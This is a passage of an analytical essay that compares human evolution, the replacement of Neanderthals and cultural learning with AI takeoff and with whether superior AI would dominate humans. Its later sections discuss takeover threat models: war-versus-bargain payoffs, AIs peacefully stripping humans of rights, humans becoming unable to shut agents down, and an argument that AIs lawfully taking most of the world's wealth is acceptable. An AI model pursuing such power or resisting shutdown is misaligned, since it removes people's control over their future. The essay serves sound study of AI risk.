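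Yudkowsky brings up Neanderthals when he asks why brains stopped getting larger. The difficulty of getting a baby's head through the birth canal is one possible reason. But he doubts that modern humans had reached a hard limit on head size, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived childbirth, and Neanderthals may have had even larger brains. He concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in recent evolutionary history, and thinks it plausible that the returns to brain size had levelled off.

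The return to a larger brain has two parts, which he is careful to separate. If B is brain size, C is cognitive ability and W is reproductive fitness, then

dW/dB = (dW/dC) × (dC/dB)

Selection enlarges the brain as long as the product of two terms exceeds the cost of the extra tissue. One term is how much ability an animal gains from more brain, and the other is how many more descendants it gains from more ability. When growth stops, either term may have fallen, or the cost may have risen. Yudkowsky's example of a gap between ability and fitness is John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, who had only one child.

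Only dC/dB, the extra ability gained from a larger brain, bears on AI, because developers pay for ability whether or not it would have led to more children. Brain growth could have stopped because cleverer people no longer had larger families, even though a larger brain still added as much ability as before.

Critics have also called the inference circular. Nobody has measured the fitness of early humans independently of their brains, so low returns are inferred from the end of brain growth and then used to explain it. The objection is partly right. Economists make a similar inference when they estimate what a good is worth to people from how much of it they buy, and this is not circular if buyers have settled on the amount they want. But Yudkowsky has to assume that brain size had settled in the same way, and nobody can check that without a separate measure of fitness. The argument does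 not depend on Neanderthals. Brain growth had stopped within our own species, since the early modern humans of Skhul and Qafzeh had larger brains than people today.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a fast but continuous takeoff. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The leap from chimpanzees to humans looks like a counterexample, but he answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture.

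Christiano argues that a trait improves gradually while selection acts on it, but that other traits can change abruptly once they start to matter. Human intelligence greatly benefits groups, but selection acts largely on individuals, who gain little by passing on their knowledge. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture could therefore have gone unused for a long time. AI developers select for usefulness from the start, so he expects it to rise more smoothly.

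In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky agrees that AI progress should look somewhat different if developers aim for generality. But he thinks the human case shows that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can open up many fields at once, because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people produced brains that could also build nuclear plants. He thinks Christiano has given a reason AI might develop differently but has not shown that it would develop smoothly.

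Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He asked why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching, and gave rough probabilities that each of three explanations is the most important:

| Explanation | Probability | Consequence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural skills are not very useful without strong general and social skills | 40% | Ability could jump even if developers aim for it |
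| Evolution did not select for cultural skills directly | 45% | Supports Christiano |
| Cultural skills are too complex to acquire without strong general and social skills | 15% | Ability could jump even if developers aim for it |

A calculation about copying supports the first explanation. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − p) people, including its inventor, before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 people when p is 90 percent and 20 when it is 95 percent, so a small improvement in learning can double how long a skill lasts. But the calculation covers only a single skill. Some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a population that gradually gets better at learning might add them one by one, without a sudden jump in its overall culture.

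Ngo also doubted that AI developers would avoid evolution's oversights. He gave only a 30 percent chance that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*. A neglected idea can also have a larger effect if researchers find it later, when they have more computing power. Developers may also train a model on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow. The useful skills would then be by-products, as culture was in evolution.

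A commenter replied to Ngo that people's goal matters more than their skill in pursuing it. If people keep judging AI systems by how useful they are, the systems should become more useful continuously, even if people are poor at improving them. This defends Christiano well for the industry as a whole, where customers and rival companies test every product, but less well for a single training run, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the model to a narrower goal. Ngo found Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing", and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

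The Neanderthal case cannot settle which of these positions is right, because the dispute is about what happened when a lineage with little culture began to acquire it. Both Neanderthals and modern humans were well past that point when they met.

### Learning that outlives the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope gives a more specific account of what was unusual about human evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and their descendants inherit only slightly altered genes. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned.

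Pope estimates how much learning was lost before culture began to preserve it. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. So even if individual brains improved gradually throughout, progress would have accelerated sharply once learning began to accumulate.

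AI training has no comparable waste, according to Pope. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than running billions of small training processes and deleting the results. They do train each new model from scratch, as Pope points out, so *a lens on the sharp left turn optimization slack*, which summarises his argument, overstates the continuity when it compares this to a single continuous lifetime. But they also use far more computation each time. If every model used ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest one. Reusing all of that work would help a little, but far less than the arrival of culture helped humans.

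Other animals also pass on learning through imitation and teaching, but none has had a human-style explosion. Pope's defenders reply that these channels carry a limited amount of information, whereas human culture can keep growing. Neanderthals are a harder case for him, because their culture was much richer than a chimpanzee's and still never grew explosively. Modern humans also had culture for tens of thousands of years before they began farming, about 10,000 years ago. Pope's figure of 100,000 counts what a culture gains in each generation but not what it forgets. Small, scattered groups can forget skills as fast as they invent them, as in the collective-brain models. The ability to pass on learning may therefore have been necessary but not sufficient for the human explosion.

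Yudkowsky considered the possibility of a one-off gain ten years before Pope's essay. He accepts that language and writing let knowledge accumulate in a new way, but doubts that humans have exhausted the benefit. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, while AIs might copy whole skills from one system to another. He suggests that humans could be 1 percent of the way past the threshold rather than 99 percent. He also gives the counterargument that going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than all later improvements. The printing press is evidence against that, since the gains that followed it seem to have been larger than those from speech or writing.

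Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AIs could speed up AI research or collect new training data that makes them more capable. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human case, because neither would suddenly make a store of unused learning available.

### Whether AI needs a culture of its own

Humans may have depended on social learning because of limits that AI does not share. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues try to explain why the brains of human ancestors more than tripled in size. In their model, larger brains store more useful knowledge but need more energy to maintain, and under the right conditions brain growth and social learning reinforce each other.

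Suppose the resources a brain needs rise with the square of the number of discoveries it makes by itself. One brain that makes ten discoveries needs 100 units, while ten brains that make one each need 10 in total. A society then uses fewer resources as long as learning from others takes less than the 90 units saved. If the resources needed rise only in proportion to the number of discoveries, a single brain also needs 10 units, and it doesn't have to learn from anyone. Some AI researchers argue that AI is closer to this second case. A model also doesn't die of old age, so its knowledge can survive without being passed to a new generation.

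If they are right, neither account of human origins settles how fast AI will develop. Even if culture was decisive for humans, a single AI system could make rapid progress without it. But the claim about costs is only partly true of today's models. The cost of running a model rises roughly in proportion to its size, but training costs rise faster because developers usually train larger models on more data. AI's stronger advantage is that a trained model can be copied exactly, while every human child must learn from scratch.

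Present models also start with a great deal of human knowledge, because developers train them on human writing. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject the common picture of such models as intelligent agents. Calling them cultural and social technologies explains where they get much of their knowledge, but AI can now add to that knowledge, for example by finding new algorithms and mathematical constructions. Language models never went through a stage like that of chimpanzees, with a capable brain and almost no culture to learn from, so they cannot repeat the jump that came at the end of it.

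### Brain volume and model scale

Brain volume is also a poor stand-in for the scale of an AI model. The closest equivalent to a model's size is probably the number of connections between neurons, which an endocast does not preserve. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by the amount of training data. A widely used rule for allocating computation increases model size and data in equal proportion, so a model three times as large gets three times the data and takes nine times the computation.

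| Comparison | Size | Learning time or data | Size × learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals and modern humans | About equal | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chimpanzees to humans | About 3 times | Perhaps 1 to 2 times | About 3 to 6 times |
| AI model to one three times as large | 3 times | 3 times | 9 times |

By this measure, tripling the size of an AI model is a larger step than going from chimpanzees to humans. But the table leaves out differences in design, which Yudkowsky thinks mattered most. It also has almost nothing to compare for Neanderthals.

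Measurements of AI systems are better evidence of how AI improves with scale than any of these skulls. Pope cites OpenAI's report that it predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. This is evidence that the aspects OpenAI chose to predict improve smoothly with scale, though a particular skill can still appear quickly. Human researchers designed all of those models, so the result cannot show how fast AI would improve once AI did much of the research itself, which is the first of Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff.

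## Whether greater intelligence brings dominance

People disagree about what would happen once AI was more intelligent than humans. A common argument starts from the relationship between humans and other animals. Humans are weaker than chimpanzees, but the future of chimpanzees depends on what humans decide, because humans are more intelligent. AI that was much more intelligent than humans could therefore end up deciding the future of humans.

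*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that this generalises from a single case. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which still kill some of them, and the smartest animal in an area does not usually control it. The essay suggests that humans crossed some threshold that other animals have not, and leaves open whether another lies between humans and AI. Its commenters suggest that the threshold was accumulated knowledge, better weapons, or shelter and stored food. One quotes David Chapman's *Better without AI*, which points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. If so, a human brain was not enough by itself to make humans dominant.

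Neanderthals provide a second case, in which both populations had large brains, tools and some culture.

### What the Neanderthal case could refute

The argument can rest on any of three claims about individual intelligence:

- **Sufficient:** the more intelligent population comes to dominate.
- **Necessary:** no population dominates another without being more intelligent.
- **Helpful:** the more intelligent population is more likely to dominate, other things being equal.

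Nobody knows how intelligent Neanderthals were, and the answer determines which claims their replacement refutes:

| Claim | Neanderthals more intelligent | Equally intelligent | Less intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Refuted | Not tested | Fits |
| Necessary | Refuted | Refuted | Fits |
| Helpful | Weak evidence against | Not tested | Weak evidence for |

The argument about AI depends only on the first claim, which has to hold only when the gap in intelligence is very large. Even if Neanderthals were slightly more intelligent and still lost, a much larger advantage might have saved them. The Neanderthal case therefore cannot refute the version of the argument that worries people most.

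It is a stronger objection to the second claim, but the fear of AI does not depend on that claim. If one population can replace another without being more intelligent, AI might also displace people without being more intelligent than they are.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who attributes human success to the collective brain, thinks the modern humans who spread across Eurasia may have been less intelligent, as individuals, than the Neanderthals they replaced. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he notes that primates with larger brains are usually better at solving problems, which would favor the larger-brained Neanderthals.

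This handicap is very small by Henrich's own figures. Later in the interview he puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at 0.24, which he calls "not very big". With that correlation, the Neanderthals' slightly larger brains would correspond to an advantage of less than two IQ points.

Henrich's examples from later history are better evidence. About 6,000 years ago, a population from northern Australia spread across seven-eighths of the continent. It had new marriage rules, and rituals that brought many communities together for months, when they taught one another and exchanged technology. The Inuit spread from northern Alaska to Greenland with boats, dog sleds and bows, and eliminated the Dorset people who lived there. He thinks the Dorset probably once had better technology but lost some of it as they scattered and fell out of contact with one another.

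All these people belonged to one species, and Henrich explains their expansions without appealing to differences in intelligence. If he is right, one group can replace another without being more intelligent, however intelligent Neanderthals were. He admits that nobody knows exactly what gave modern humans their advantage in Eurasia. He suggests projectile weapons or institutions that connected more people, and notes DNA evidence that European Neanderthals lived in very small groups and that the newcomers had a larger population.

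### AI as a cultural learner

Patel suggested to Henrich that if modern humans replaced Neanderthals because they were better at sharing knowledge, AIs might have the same advantage to a greater degree. Besides copying everything they know, AIs might exchange their internal states directly instead of using words, and their population could grow as fast as people could build hardware.

Henrich agreed that AI has great potential to expand the collective brain, though he said he had no strong opinions on the subject. He was most interested in AI as a tool for groups of people, who have things they care about and want to invent. He also worried that AIs might copy too well. Many human innovations came from copying mistakes or chance meetings, and wars, pandemics and bad weather keep forcing societies to adapt. A uniform population of AIs could lose these sources of novelty.

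Uniformity can lower a group's chance of solving a problem. If ten people each have a 20 percent chance of solving it, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If ten identical AIs all make the same attempt, the chance remains 20 percent.

Patel replied that exact copying could also help people experiment. They could copy a company of AIs a thousand times while it was at its best, and test the copies against companies with other cultures. Henrich thought a perfect copy might fail ten years later because its surroundings had changed, but accepted that keeping many variants could solve this. His worry is therefore about how people would run a population of AIs, not about a fixed limit on what AIs can do.

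*Limits to Learning* draws a stricter conclusion from Henrich's work. It argues that knowledge comes mostly from trial and error, which no individual can do enough of, so even a very intelligent AI could not get far beyond what it had learned from others. AlphaGo Zero, an AI that plays the board game Go, surpassed centuries of human experience within days because it could generate unlimited data by playing against itself. An AI trying to take over the world would have no simulator to practice in, so it would have to learn from real attempts, and people would notice the failures.

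The essay illustrates how much data matters with a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Many would choose the papers, but the choice supports the essay less than it seems to, because someone has to write those papers and more intelligent researchers might write them sooner. A commenter similarly objects that intelligence affects how fast one learns.

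The limit also applies less well to AI than to people. Thousands of copies of a model can try different things at once, and developers can train the next model on the results. *Limits to Learning* treats groups of AIs as a separate case. If people let AI agents run part of the economy, the agents could develop a separate culture that humans could not follow, and humans might come to depend on them too much to shut them down. The essay therefore calls for something like the separation of powers in government, so that no small group of agents gains too much control.

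### Teams of AI agents

A similar disagreement arises over *How Smart Are Humans?*, which suggests that language accounts for most of the human advantage over other primates. Because language can be acquired only once, the paper reasons, AI might have the abilities of a genius but not of a god. A commenter replies that human language is a primitive way to share knowledge, since copying an expert is far easier than training a student to the same level, and AIs might even merge two minds.

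The essay's author accepts that unchecked AIs would end up with most of the power on earth, but thinks the source of their advantage matters. If it comes from working together, developers can stop copies from communicating and still get useful work from each one. They can also try to align each AI before letting it join a group. The commenter replies that a group of AIs collectively far smarter than any group of humans would be as hard to oversee as a single brilliant AI. Both can be right, because separating the AIs protects people only while developers are willing to do it. Two projects from 2026 show why developers might not be willing.

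In August 2026, dozens of agents running on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians had expected to spend years translating it into a form a computer could check. The agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

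The agents' first attempts failed. After some early success, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of theorems and their dependencies and lets agents search for results they can reuse. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes agents checking one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned proof after another agent pointed out a mistake.

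This resembles Henrich's account of human groups, in which a better way of sharing knowledge lets people do more without becoming individually smarter. It was not a controlled experiment, since the platform also made the proof software run faster. People were also responsible for the improvement. Tianyi Peng, Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha built the platform, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. Peng, who also works at Anthropic, set the goal and occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, but the only mathematics a human wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof.

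People had a larger role in the second project, which Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes. Over 24 days, engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents that formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people and publish the initial plan they gave the agents. The project also exposed a problem in one published argument, and the new proof avoids the problem by taking another route.

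Both teams of agents started from proofs that humans had already found. The mathematician with a grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem said we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. AI has also found new mathematics in work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. But these two projects are evidence that many agents can divide a huge task and build on one another's work.

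That ability may not carry over to work that is harder to check. In open-ended research, AIs might recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempts or prefer their own output to better work by others.

If AIs prefer their own output, this would do the most damage to a collective brain, which improves only if its members recognise and copy better work. In the mathematics projects, a computer program did much of this selection by rejecting every faulty proof. Most research has no such program, so a large team of AIs could pass on its mistakes as efficiently as its discoveries. Better models may overcome this problem, and people can do some of the selection in the meantime.

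### Conflict and trade

An AI that could dominate humans might still prefer to live peacefully with them. Matthew Barnett makes this case in the comments on Carlsmith's (2024) post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which examines when an AI would have reason to seek power over humans. Barnett argues that war is expensive and risky, and that an AI could instead grow rich lawfully by selling its services. AIs also might not all take the same side, and a future war might be fought between two coalitions, each containing both humans and AIs.

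Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, answers that the same reasoning would have predicted that the Neanderthals would survive, because violence was harmful to modern humans too, they could have traded peacefully instead, and they often fought one another. Grunewald adds that AIs, like modern humans, might have a larger and faster-growing population than their rivals and compete with them for land and energy.

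Barnett accepts that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition with a more intelligent one. He rejects the stronger claim that this happens by default unless the more intelligent population shares the other's values. He calls the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent "rather weak".

Schoenemann and colleagues' comparison of brain regions supports Barnett on that last point, but it does not make the case more reassuring. If Neanderthals were as intelligent as modern humans, they disappeared without facing a smarter rival. Grunewald's reply also has a weakness, because he assumes that the activities of modern humans were largely responsible for the disappearance. Inbreeding and small numbers might have been enough to cause it, and competition for food could have contributed without any fighting.

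A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* brings up the Hawk-Dove game from game theory, in which peace depends on how harmful fighting is relative to the value of the prize. Animals compete for a resource worth V. Hawks fight for it, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury with harm C. Doves give way to hawks and share with other doves. If C is less than V, the whole population becomes hawks. If C is greater than V, the population settles at a share of V/C hawks, so with V = 2 and C = 10 only 20 percent fight.

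The basic game assumes that the rivals are equally strong. Suppose instead that AIs and humans are bargaining over resources worth 100, and that the AIs would win a war with probability p at a cost to themselves of c. War is then worth 100p − c to the AIs, and they should accept any peaceful deal that offers more:

| AIs' chance of winning | Cost of war to AIs | Value of war to AIs | Most that humans can keep |
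|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 99% | 2 | 97 | 3 |

Peace is possible in both cases, but in the second it leaves humans with almost nothing. Barnett points out that people with different values already live together without constantly trying to seize power. But most live among others of roughly similar strength, or under laws that protect the weak. His point about mixed coalitions is a better defence, because the table puts all AIs on one side.

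Trade does not guarantee humans a living either. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But if an AI can do a day of someone's work for $5 of computing power, few customers will pay a person much more than $5. Earning $5 is better than earning nothing, but it may not be enough to buy food. Wages would fall less if computing power were scarce, because AIs would then be too expensive to use for everything. People who own land or shares in AI companies could also live on the income, as long as AIs respected their property.

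In Horan and colleagues' model, modern humans benefited from trading among themselves, and their success left less game for Neanderthals. AIs that traded mainly among themselves could likewise outcompete people without attacking them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also commented on Carlsmith's post, describes a possible outcome in which AIs that had gained power peacefully decide that humans use too many resources, reduce their rights by legal means, and leave a small human population in something like a nature reserve.

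Barnett finds a peaceful takeover much less troubling. He expects AIs to have minds as rich as human ones, and sees little reason to object if such beings lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth. Cotton-Barratt agrees that AIs should be able to acquire wealth, but thinks their creators are responsible for what kind of AIs they turn out to be.

Barnett also suggests that humans' best hope of long-term survival, "perhaps like the Neanderthals", may be to merge with AIs. The precedent is not encouraging, since so little Neanderthal DNA survives in living people. In *Human evolution and AI evolution (with Dwarkesh Patel)* (Greenberg, 2024), Patel takes this small share as a sign of how modern humans treated Neanderthals.

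### How AI differs from a rival population

Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same animals, and most models of the replacement depend on that overlap. AI mainly needs electricity, chips and space to house them, so it competes with people for energy and land but not for most of the other things they need.

The survival of chimpanzees suggests that this difference matters. As Greenberg points out, chimpanzees are still here, while the populations most similar to modern humans have all disappeared. The gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is far larger than any gap between modern humans and Neanderthals, so if intelligence alone decided who survived, chimpanzees should have disappeared first. Competition for the same resources fits both cases better. But developers are building AI to do the work that people do, so AI and people compete more directly in the economy than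 in nature. And although chimpanzees have survived, they have no say over their future.

AI also depends on people in a way that modern humans never depended on Neanderthals. People run the power stations, make the chips and repair the data centres, so AIs that eliminated humans today would soon stop working. Robots could gradually remove this protection by taking over those jobs. Meanwhile, people may become just as dependent on AI, which *Limits to Learning* warns about.

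The largest difference is that people design AI. Neanderthals could not choose what modern humans wanted, test how they would behave, or decide how many of them would arrive. AI developers can do all three to some extent. Their methods are imperfect, and competition gives them reasons to build more capable AI before improving those methods.
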